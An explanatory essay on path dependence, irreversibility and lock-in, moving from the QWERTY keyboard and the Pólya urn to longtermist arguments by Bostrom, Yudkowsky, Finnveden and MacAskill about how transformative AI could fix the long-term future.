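# Path dependence and irreversibility in long-term planning for transformative AI

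## What path dependence, irreversibility and lock-in mean

A process is path dependent if its eventual outcome depends on its earlier events. A step is irreversible if people cannot undo it, or can undo it only with great difficulty or expense. Economists developed both ideas by studying subjects such as typewriters, railway tracks and national parks, and some writers on the far future have since applied them to civilisation as a whole. These writers argue that choices around the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could settle some features of the future for a very long time. Many of them are longtermists, who regard improving the very long-term future as a key moral priority. They usually have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel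 and Carl Shulman, from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

The argument claims that events could have gone otherwise, that their result will last, and that people can foresee whether the result will be good or bad. These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true without the other two. The economics of path dependence began with the first claim.

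### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of path dependence is the typewriter, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and because the machine printed on the underside of the carriage, the typist could not see the result until she lifted it. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics made the last adjustments, including moving the R to the top row so that a salesman could quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row. *Separating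 Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), a discussion paper from the University of Strathclyde, concludes that the layout was about as close as its designers could get to an optimal solution to a serious but temporary problem.

By the 1880s some rival typewriters had no typebars to jam, and a few of them carried an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, could spell over 70 percent of English words. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of that decade. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving quickly towards QWERTY as its standard.

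David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typing schools and manuals first taught on Remington's QWERTY layout. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew QWERTY, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines. David lists three conditions for such a process. The parts of the system have to match (a typist's skill is of little use on another keyboard), the system becomes cheaper for each user as more people join it, and some of the investment, here the typists' training, is hard to reverse. Refitting a machine with different keys was becoming cheaper while retraining typists was becoming more expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

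The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a more general theory. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a condition that economists call increasing returns. In his model "random" early events can lock an economy into a path once one technology's lead passes a threshold. The path need not be efficient, ordinary knowledge of supply and demand does not predict it, and standard taxes or subsidies do not easily change it. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of path dependence when a model's final behaviour depends on the course of its training run, which is a different subject.)

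### The Pólya urn

David's article also refers to the Pólya urn, a probability model that lets us calculate exactly how much an early event matters compared with a later one.

Put one red and one black ball in an urn. Draw a ball at random, return it together with another ball of its colour, and repeat without end. If the urn holds r red balls among n, the chance of drawing red is r/n. A red draw raises the red share to (r+1)/(n+1), and a black draw lowers it to r/(n+1). Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives

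(r/n) × (r+1)/(n+1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n+1) = r/n.

The expected share of red after the next draw therefore equals the present share. The same holds for every later draw, so the present share is also the expected final share.

The expected final share of red balls starts at 1/2. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls out of three and the expected share rises to 2/3. If it is black, the expected share falls to 1/3. Either result moves it by almost 17 percentage points. By the hundredth draw, the urn holds 101 balls. Suppose 50 are red and 51 are black. Drawing a red ball raises the expected share from 49.5 percent to 50 percent, and drawing a black ball lowers it to about 49 percent. The same act now changes the expected share by only about half a percentage point.

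The range of likely outcomes also narrows. Before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely, with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. After 99 draws that came out nearly even, it is about 5 points. The narrowing is gradual, so no single draw marks the point of lock-in.

In this simple urn the colours settle at some mixed proportion. The keyboard market resembles a generalised version in which a lead brings a more than proportional advantage. If, for example, the chance of drawing a colour were proportional to the square of the number of balls of that colour, two red balls and one black would give red a 4/5 chance on the next draw instead of 2/3. David cites a theorem by Arthur and two co-authors that, in urns with unbounded increasing returns, the share of one colour tends to 100 percent with probability one, although nobody can predict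 which colour.

It is unclear how far the urn model applies to history. The urn's rule never changes, and nobody takes balls out or tips the urn over, whereas conquerors, reformers and inventors have many times changed the rules or undone earlier outcomes. David presented QWERTY as an illustration and said that how much of the world works this way was an open empirical issue.

### Is bad lock-in rare?

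The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that history matters in this sense, but doubted that markets get stuck with bad choices that people could have avoided. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divides path dependence into three degrees and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats.

If the two formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, the early choice had lasting effects but did no harm. This is first-degree path dependence. Suppose instead that Betamax later turned out to be better in ways that early buyers could not have known about. Buyers might then regret VHS, but they made no mistake given what they knew, and Liebowitz and Margolis call this second-degree path dependence. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error: a better outcome was feasible, the information to recognise it existed,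 and people failed to reach it anyway. Most early buyers might have preferred Betamax, for example, with each of them unaware that the others did too. (Liebowitz and Margolis do not think that Betamax was in fact the better format.)

On their account, only avoidable error conflicts with standard economics, and it should be rare because somebody usually stands to profit from moving people to a better technique. A supplier can sell the technique below cost at first and recover the loss later, and users can communicate and switch together. If all such arrangements would cost more than they gained, staying with the existing technique is efficient.

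The keyboard evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis more than it supports the popular version of David's story. David had cited US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Surveying the controversy in *Path Dependence*, Puffert accepts that those experiments were dubious and that the case against switching "appears to stand". Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, describes a 2009 laboratory experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for market participants who stayed with an inferior product and found none.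 However, a laboratory session is short, and its participants have not spent years learning to type. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because third parties taught touch typing on it.

Defenders of path dependence mostly replied that their claim had never been about avoidable error. David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Puffert adds that in the well-known cases people typically have poor foresight and learn which option is better only after switching has become expensive. He also points out that path dependence determines who wins and who loses, which the three degrees do not address.

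Britain's coal wagons are perhaps the best candidate for avoidable lock-in. The railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Scott's estimates, as reported by Puffert, suggest that replacing them would have saved about 56 percent of railway operating costs and earned a social return of about 24 percent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the wagons had been replaced. After the Second World War the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and a remedy soon followed. The case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's test only if the gain would have covered the cost of changing the property rights earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

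This dispute is of limited help in planning for transformative AI. The argument that bad lock-in is rare depends on suppliers being able to profit from a better outcome and on affected people being able to bargain over it. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves mention that the literature's reasons for market failure include some affected parties not yet being born. In *Path Dependence*, a later encyclopedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) find no empirical support for inferior lock-in in private markets but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Constitutions, wars and the division of territory are nonmarket contexts, so QWERTY and the scarcity of proven cases among consumer goods are both weak evidence about them.

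Unforeseeable mistakes may also deserve more of a planner's attention than avoidable ones. They still leave people with the worse outcome, although Liebowitz and Margolis see no inefficiency in them because nobody could have chosen better with the knowledge available. A planner who expects to learn more later has a reason to keep decisions easy to reverse.

### Measuring the way back

Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, offer a definition that makes this idea more precise. They wrote it for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and they had in mind choices such as whether the movement should ally itself with a political party. The reversibility of a decision to leave state A for state B is

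1 / (the direct cost of returning to A).

The simplest example is a white cloth. Anyone can dye it black at any time, but making it white again takes much more work, so the decision to dye it has low reversibility. If a decision can't be undone, the direct cost of reversing it is infinite and its reversibility is zero.

"Direct cost" here means the cost of returning to an earlier state, excluding any cost of being in that state. If a government built over Sequoia National Park and later wanted to restore it, the direct cost would include demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals. It would exclude the tax revenue lost from the businesses that had to leave. Reversibility in this sense is one influence on option value, the expected value of still having a choice available.

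On this definition, irreversibility is a matter of degree and can change with time. Abandoning QWERTY in 1880 would have meant replacing a few thousand machines, but by 1900 it would have meant retraining a large share of typists. Irreversibility may also depend on who has to make the change, since a change that a government could make easily may be far beyond the means of the people it governs.

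The formula does not include how the world came to be in state B, so path dependence and irreversibility can each occur without the other. Liebowitz and Margolis mention someone who parts his hair on the left on a whim and then does so for the rest of his life. The outcome is contingent and lasts for decades, but he could undo it in seconds with a comb. By contrast, the expansion of the Sun will irreversibly make life on Earth impossible in a few billion years, whatever course human history has taken.

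A less obvious case follows from Schubert and Garfinkel's argument about social movements. Suppose that each year, until a movement takes some irreversible step, there is at least a 1 percent chance that it will do so. The probability that it has taken the step is then at least 63 percent after a century and over 99 percent after five centuries. If the movement survives long enough, early events affect almost nothing except when it takes the step. Now suppose that there are two such steps, equally likely each year, and that taking either one rules out the other. The movement will still almost certainly take one of them, but which one is a matter of chance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason similarly that a society with a fixed yearly probability of entering some stable state should be expected to enter one eventually. A society could therefore be almost certain to stabilise even if the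 form in which it does so is path-dependent.

### Three accounts of lock-in

Writers on the far future use "lock-in" for outcomes that are both contingent and lasting, but they define it differently. The differences are clearest in the case of a hypothetical ruler who controls the whole world, does not age and faces no rival. He could dissolve his regime tomorrow by giving an order, but he never will.

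The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Whether a ruler's regime meets this definition depends on whose abilities count, since the ruler can easily change it but his subjects almost certainly cannot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the definition because it requires deciding which entities have which options, which is especially difficult for entities created to disfavour certain changes. An AI system that has the power to rewrite a constitution but a settled aversion to doing so would be an example. The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that cases in which the powerful could change course but will not are among the central ones the term should capture.

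Another definition drops ability and calls a state of society locked in if it will very probably persist, so the ruler counts. But MacAskill finds this definition unsatisfactory too. If it is too permissive about what counts as persisting, it includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, and if it is too strict, it excludes a society confined to an endless cycle of boom and bust. It also misses events that shape the future without preserving anything in particular. MacAskill's example is a contest between the United States and China for global dominance after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but who won could still make a large difference to the long run.

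Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and there is much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are roughly those of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random, so they are neither a particular person's guesses nor fully objective. The narrowing range of outcomes in the Pólya urn is an example of this kind of lock-in. It also shows that the definition has no sharp boundary, because somebody has to decide how large a fall in uncertainty is enough.

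This definition fits the ruler's case well. Before he took power, many futures were open, and afterwards most of them are very unlikely, even if he could in principle still bring them about. His regime can also be described as stable against everything except his own decisions. The paper focuses mainly on "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This lock-in need not be eternal, and a case that ended after a billion years because of an encounter with aliens would still count.

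One acknowledged weakness of the definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to enforce somebody's current best guess about how society should look from the settled convictions of a society that has reflected for a long time and remains willing to reconsider. If both are equally unlikely to change, both are equally locked in, although most people would find the rash decision far more worrying. The definition also makes the ruler's history matter, which may seem odd. If every course of events had led to the same kind of ruler, his accession would not have reduced anyone's well-informed uncertainty and so would not have been a lock-in event, even though his subjects would be no freer.

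MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", and he sets three conditions for it. First, the effects of an event could easily not have occurred had history gone differently. Second, they last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. Third, they change, in expectation, what we should think about the value of future civilisation, even in the very distant future. He proposes these conditions to answer the objection that the effects of present actions "wash out", or fade until the long-run future is the same as it would have been without those actions.

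The ruler meets the first condition if his rise could easily have failed, and the second if his influence lasts, regardless of whether he could have ended it. To see how the third condition differs, suppose that two contenders had fought for control of the world, with no reason to expect a better future under one than under the other. Either victory would settle a great deal about the future, so it would count as lock-in for Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. But one contender winning instead of the other would not satisfy MacAskill's third condition, because the expected value of the future would be the same in both cases. MacAskill describes lock-in, under the definition based on uncertainty, as basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence. That seems slightly imprecise, because under that definition some feature of the world becomes predictable, and a feature can be entirely predictable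 without our knowing how good it is.

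## How the argument developed in rationality and effective altruism writing

Worries about lock-in entered this literature through the study of human extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This definition covers a civilisation that survives but is permanently stunted, as well as one that dies out. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be extremely horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover from it. By his definition, the same empire would be an existential disaster if nobody could ever remove it.

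Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs" and described three other kinds of disaster, including "crunches" and "shrieks". A crunch would occur if a fundamentalist world government used surveillance or mind control to stop technological progress permanently. A shriek could occur if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals, because the advanced civilisation that followed might realise only a tiny part of what was possible. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs but gave shrieks a substantial probability.

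Path dependence is clearest in the remaining category, "whimpers". If future minds can copy themselves almost instantly, those that spend part of their resources on play or other hobbies will lose ground to those that spend everything on growth, and the things we value may slowly disappear. Although this could take a very long time, Bostrom argued that near-term choices may determine whether such a competition starts at all, because it could be impossible to stop once it had begun. He thereby added to the older fear of extinction the premise that people might have to act long before any damage appeared.

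He thought that the only way to prevent such a competition might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines this agency as one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A world government would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

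A singleton could end arms races and prevent the wasteful scramble for space that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted in its absence. But it would also remove the usual ways bad regimes end. At present, rival states overtake or invade a badly run country, its people emigrate, and better societies elsewhere inspire reform. Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that one with good enough surveillance "might be perpetually stable". So the institution he proposed as protection against one permanent loss could cause another. Later proposals for managing lock-in face the same difficulty.

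Some critics reject the whole classification scheme. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk unnecessarily high, since it excludes worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering but leave humanity able to recover. Bostrom had written that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. Still, the critics are right that the category excludes any harm that isn't permanent, however much suffering it causes.

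### Yudkowsky on fixing today's values

Bostrom's paper left open what goals a superintelligence should have, and Eliezer Yudkowsky took up that question. He is a self-taught AI theorist whose blog posts became the core texts of the rationalists, an online community interested in clear thinking and the risks of AI. He wanted to build an AI that could rewrite its own program many times while keeping its goals unchanged. If anyone succeeded, those goals would be very hard to change later, so it would be very important to choose them well.

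Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, wrongly guessing that the diamond is there. His decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because that is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

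Several details of the proposal guard against settling humanity's future too early. If that future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait. Steering humanity into one narrow future should require much more agreement than steering it away from a bad one. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop visibly and safely rather than guess. The entry *coherent extrapolated volition* on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, quotes Yudkowsky making the same point about cases in which the extrapolation could reach more than one result.

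He was equally firm that the programmers should not write in their own opinions. In his 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he gives libertarianism, socialism and making people happy as examples of what the "good guys" would leave out. Arbital's encyclopedia entry on the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists a common reaction that illustrates the danger: the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

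The same entry records the obvious objection that people want different things, so whoever chooses the method for combining their wishes has already determined much of the result. Yudkowsky partly addressed this by letting the procedure rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured doing so. But the first version would determine whether they did, and a bad one might leave itself in place. The proposal therefore reduces the risk of fixing one generation's values but does not eliminate it.

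Five years later, Yudkowsky defended a premise that seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that any future "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish to avoid endless repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time.

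If he is right, choosing to let the future go its own way would have a foreseeable and very bad result. People would have to pass on something of their values without committing to their present opinions. The essay answers an imagined opponent who thinks that a galaxy full of alien minds could be worthwhile in its own way, and that we are merely prejudiced in favour of minds like our own. The disagreement returned in 2025, when MacAskill asked how bad it would be if another species took humanity's place.

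### From extinction to the course of the future

In the early 2010s, philosophers in the effective altruism movement tried to explain why lasting effects should matter so much. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, used Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would destroy all future generations.

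Bostrom estimated the value of a small reduction in extinction risk. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it can provide 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then adds 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation. This figure excludes space settlement.

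In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Nick Beckstead used the same kind of reasoning to argue more broadly that what matters most, in expectation, is the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions of years or longer. Extinction is a particularly large change of trajectory, but if the future is vast, making all of it 1 percent better would be worth about as much as reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point. The size of the future is an equally strong reason to pursue any improvement that lasts as long, but it is no reason to merely speed progress up a little, since that soon makes no difference to where civilisation is heading.

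Beckstead's argument thus also needed the premise that changes short of extinction can last. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described one way they could in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). In what he called a naive model, machines replace human labour until wages fall below the cost of living, and all income goes to the owners of machines, land and ideas. Those owners can keep reinvesting, so whatever shares of resources they hold when AI arrives become "sticky". Christiano was less interested in who held the resources than in which values guided their use. His model does not require conquest or a singleton, but it assumes that property rights survive the transition.

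Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought these ideas to a wide readership. Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he counted "unrecoverable dystopia" as one, along with extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. Such a dystopia might be one that a few people impose on the rest, one that most people mistakenly want, or one that nobody wants but nobody can escape. Ord therefore recommended that humanity reach safety first and deliberate at length before doing anything irreversible.

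None of this showed that a society could preserve its values for so long. The physicist Jess Riedel examined that question in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). The paper argued that machines able to perform almost all tasks at least as well as humans would make it technologically possible to fix the values that determine the future irreversibly, provided that institutions cooperated enough. It claimed that this was feasible, without predicting that it would happen, and it assumed only AI at about the human level, not a sudden leap to superintelligence.

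Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was more hesitant. In 2021 he published a series of essays arguing that this century could be the most important in history. That November he added a post whose title called lock-in a "weak point" in the series.

By the following summer, the EA Forum had a reference entry titled *Value lock-in*, which defines the term as a state in which the values determining the long-term future "can no longer be altered". This definition depends on what people are able to change, so it has the same difficulties with an all-powerful ruler as other definitions of that kind. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in August 2022, compares history to molten glass. People can blow the glass into many shapes while it is hot, but at some point it may cool and set into a shape that could be beautiful or deformed. It could also shatter.

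The image combines the claims that society is unusually malleable now and that it will harden. MacAskill's book also gave readers a way to compare possible changes by their significance (how much value a change adds while it lasts), persistence (how long it lasts) and contingency (whether it would have come about anyway). These measures don't directly address whether people can tell in advance which changes will be good. MacAskill had asked Finnveden to set out the technical case behind the image in *AGI and Lock-in*, which first appeared that October.

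Hanson was unconvinced by the book's chapter on lock-in. In a 2022 response, he argued that an immortal ruler's values could still change. He also suspected that MacAskill had underestimated the dangers of central power, because a world authority strong enough to hold back competition while humanity reflected might itself bring about the uniformity MacAskill feared. Hanson thought values could also become stable with nobody in charge, if some of them outcompeted the rest.

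MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought have made the most ambitious version of the argument so far. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) divides work on the long-term future into Surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes that leave a future of roughly zero value, and Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. Let S be the probability of survival and F the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is then S × F.

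MacAskill illustrates the comparison with an 80 percent chance of survival (S = 0.8) and a future that, if we survive, achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value (F = 0.1). He says these figures are close to his own views. Eliminating every risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as it could be, with the risks to survival unchanged, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much value as removing all risk to survival. The ratio is very sensitive to S and F, and rises to 361 if S is 0.95 and F is 0.05.

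These figures measure how much room there is for improvement. They do not show that anyone can achieve it, which MacAskill regards as the strongest argument against his position, so he puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark of priority". Setting F at 0.1 is also more an ethical judgement than a forecast. Someone who thinks a prosperous and peaceful world would already be nearly as good as possible would set F much higher, and if S and F are both 0.8, the ratio is exactly 1.

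In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from the same series, MacAskill expects events this century to reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) by about a third. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

In the Pólya urn, the first draw reduces the variance of the final share of red balls by one third, from 1/12 to 1/18. MacAskill in effect treats the present century as something like the first draw. However, the fall in variance measures only how much becomes settled, and chance or people whom nobody can influence might settle a good deal of it.

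### Does every serious loss amount to a catastrophe?

If many kinds of events could have permanent effects, the older advice to concentrate on existential risk may be too narrow. Bostrom stated that advice in a 2002 paper as a rule called "maxipok", and repeated it in a 2013 paper. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which means any future without an existential catastrophe. He described it in both papers as at best a rule of thumb.

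In January 2026 MacAskill published a direct criticism of Maxipok. His example is a world in which terrorists might use engineered diseases to wipe out humanity. Governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but would lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If a surviving future without the world government has a value of 1, keeping the present system is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 in expectation, and the world government is worth 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Maxipok nevertheless favours the world government, because a loss of 5 percent is too small to be an existential catastrophe. With these numbers, the world government would be the better choice only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1 percent.

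According to MacAskill, anyone who follows maxipok without exception must be assuming that cases like this hardly ever arise. He calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, whatever we do, the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe has a very strongly two-peaked distribution across possible futures, with nearly all the probability close to the best outcome or close to worthlessness. If that were true, we could only do good by moving probability from the bad peak to the good one.

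One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that any society wise enough to survive might be drawn towards the best way of living. MacAskill replies that an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care. A second reason is that there might be a low limit on how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would reach. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, so on this view the distribution would have a long tail of terrible futures instead of a second peak.

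The third reason, which resembles Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, is that the best use of matter and energy may be so much better than all others that a civilisation either devotes itself to that use or achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill thinks this could be true but would not bet on it. The evidence from human experience is mixed, and it is of little help in judging how a galaxy could best be used. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense, but experiments on perception suggest that felt intensity grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus.

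He also argues that Dichotomy fails even if the third reason is sound. Different groups may control different parts of space, with some using their share in the best way and others wasting theirs. The total value then rises smoothly with the fraction of space used well, and could be 20 or 60 percent of the maximum as easily as 0 or 100. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that dividing space very finely would have the opposite effect, because the differences between territories would average out and most futures would be about equally good.

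Both can be right, depending on the number of groups. Suppose each group independently has a 10 percent chance of using its resources in the best way and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected total is 10 percent of the maximum however many groups there are. With four groups, the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so outcomes vary widely. With ten thousand groups, it is 0.3 points, and nearly every future in which humanity survives is worth about 10 percent of the maximum. Avoiding extinction before the division is important in that second case, but it is not the only thing that matters, because raising each group's chance from 10 to 20 percent would double the value of the future. Having many groups does make influence harder for anyone who can reach only a few of them.

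MacAskill's most general argument is that we do not know whether value is two-peaked or spread out. If we give some weight to theories of each kind, our overall distribution will have probability in the middle. This is true but has limited force, because someone who is 90 percent confident in a two-peaked theory still has most of their probability at the two ends, and may reasonably keep giving most of their attention to moving it from one end to the other.

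Other commenters questioned whether Bostrom had ever needed Dichotomy. One, who had previously argued against relying too heavily on maxipok, pointed out that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, only more or less useful than the alternatives. In this commenter's view, MacAskill had refuted only "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle. The commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, which holds that most lock-ins that would foreseeably take us away from the best outcomes would leave the world less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

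Bostrom's papers support the commenter's interpretation. In 2013 he counted as an existential catastrophe any "flawed realization" in which humanity reaches its full technological powers but achieves only a small part of the possible value and cannot feasibly correct this. He also wrote that a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting to make the long-run use of resources "slightly more efficient". He would have had little reason to care about slight improvements if he believed that every future was either nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

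The two sides therefore disagree about less than their slogans suggest. MacAskill's illustrative expectation, a future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one, is near the line between a disappointing survival and an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, so much of what MacAskill calls Flourishing could be described as reducing existential risk. They disagree mainly about lasting losses of perhaps 5 to 80 percent. MacAskill's example shows that such losses can outweigh a small risk of extinction. According to the weaker form of Dichotomy, they are uncommon among the lock-ins we can foresee. Neither side has offered more than plausible scenarios as evidence of how common they are.

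There is also a practical argument for maxipok. Another commenter noted that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to destroy the world but would find it far harder to agree on which values or decision procedures should last. A less precise aim that rivals can share may do more good than a better one that divides them. MacAskill suggests focusing on any event whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand, rather than on existential catastrophe. Whether that would work better depends on how well people can recognise such events, and the commenter who defended the rule of thumb complained that the essay had not shown this.

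### Would something else replace humanity?

Someone who rejects Dichotomy might still focus on extinction, because perhaps the effects of everything else fade over time and only extinction has effects that are both permanent and easy to evaluate. An empty universe stays empty, and we only need to believe that civilisation is better than nothing to know that this is a loss.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill disputes this reasoning by asking what would happen after humanity disappeared. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would develop high intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth will remain habitable. If all life on Earth died, or if high intelligence never evolved again, he thinks it about 50 percent likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction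 would therefore mostly affect who occupies this region, and only sometimes whether anyone does.

Let H be the expected value of a civilisation descended from humans, R the expected value of a replacement, and q the probability that a replacement appears. The long-run value of preventing extinction is

H − q × R.

A sceptic who cannot say which civilisation would be better might treat them as equal (R = H). MacAskill suggests, as an illustration, that preventing extinction could then be worth 75 percent less than if nothing took our place. Two successive replacements, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, would produce that figure, since the probability that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

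The result depends heavily on R, the value of a replacement civilisation relative to human civilisation. If the replacement would be half as good, the long-run value of preventing extinction falls by 37.5 percent. If it would be a third better, preventing extinction has no long-run value, and if it would be better still, the value is negative. So the case for preventing extinction involves comparing civilisations, as MacAskill says.

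Both probabilities are personal judgements, and there are reasons to think 75 percent is too high for many kinds of extinction. Bostrom had written in 2013 that a successor species was very far from certain to appear, particularly if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. He added that a new intelligent species might lack the qualities we have reason to value.

His 2002 paper suggests a further problem. We see no sign of aliens, which implies that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space is extremely improbable. If that step is an early one, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, surviving mammals have already passed it and might well produce another civilisation, but aliens should be rare. If the step is the evolution of technological intelligence, a successor on Earth and an alien civilisation are both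 unlikely. The two chances are therefore not independent. With a 60 percent chance of a successor on Earth and a 10 percent chance of aliens, for instance, q, the chance of at least one replacement, would be 64 percent after a catastrophe that spared other mammals and only 10 percent after one that killed all life on Earth.

Even with a 75 percent discount, preventing extinction would be enormously valuable. Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives would fall to twenty-five million. The discount does affect how extinction ranks against other lasting events, but the argument proves less here than it first appears to. A thorough sceptic who treats all future civilisations as equal in expectation would still give preventing extinction a quarter of its value, but would see no value in improving the course of civilisation, because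 no course is foreseeably better than another. On this view, extinction is still the only event with foreseeable permanent effects.

MacAskill's stronger point concerns AI takeover. If AI systems disempowered or killed humanity, they would probably build a civilisation of their own, so q would be close to 1 and, for the thorough sceptic, preventing a takeover would have almost no long-run value. Yet many people who doubt that we can predictably improve the future also regard preventing a takeover as one of the most important things anyone can do for it. They must believe that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, which is a judgement about the quality of different futures. *Better Futures* relies on the same judgement when it counts a takeover among the outcomes of roughly zero value.

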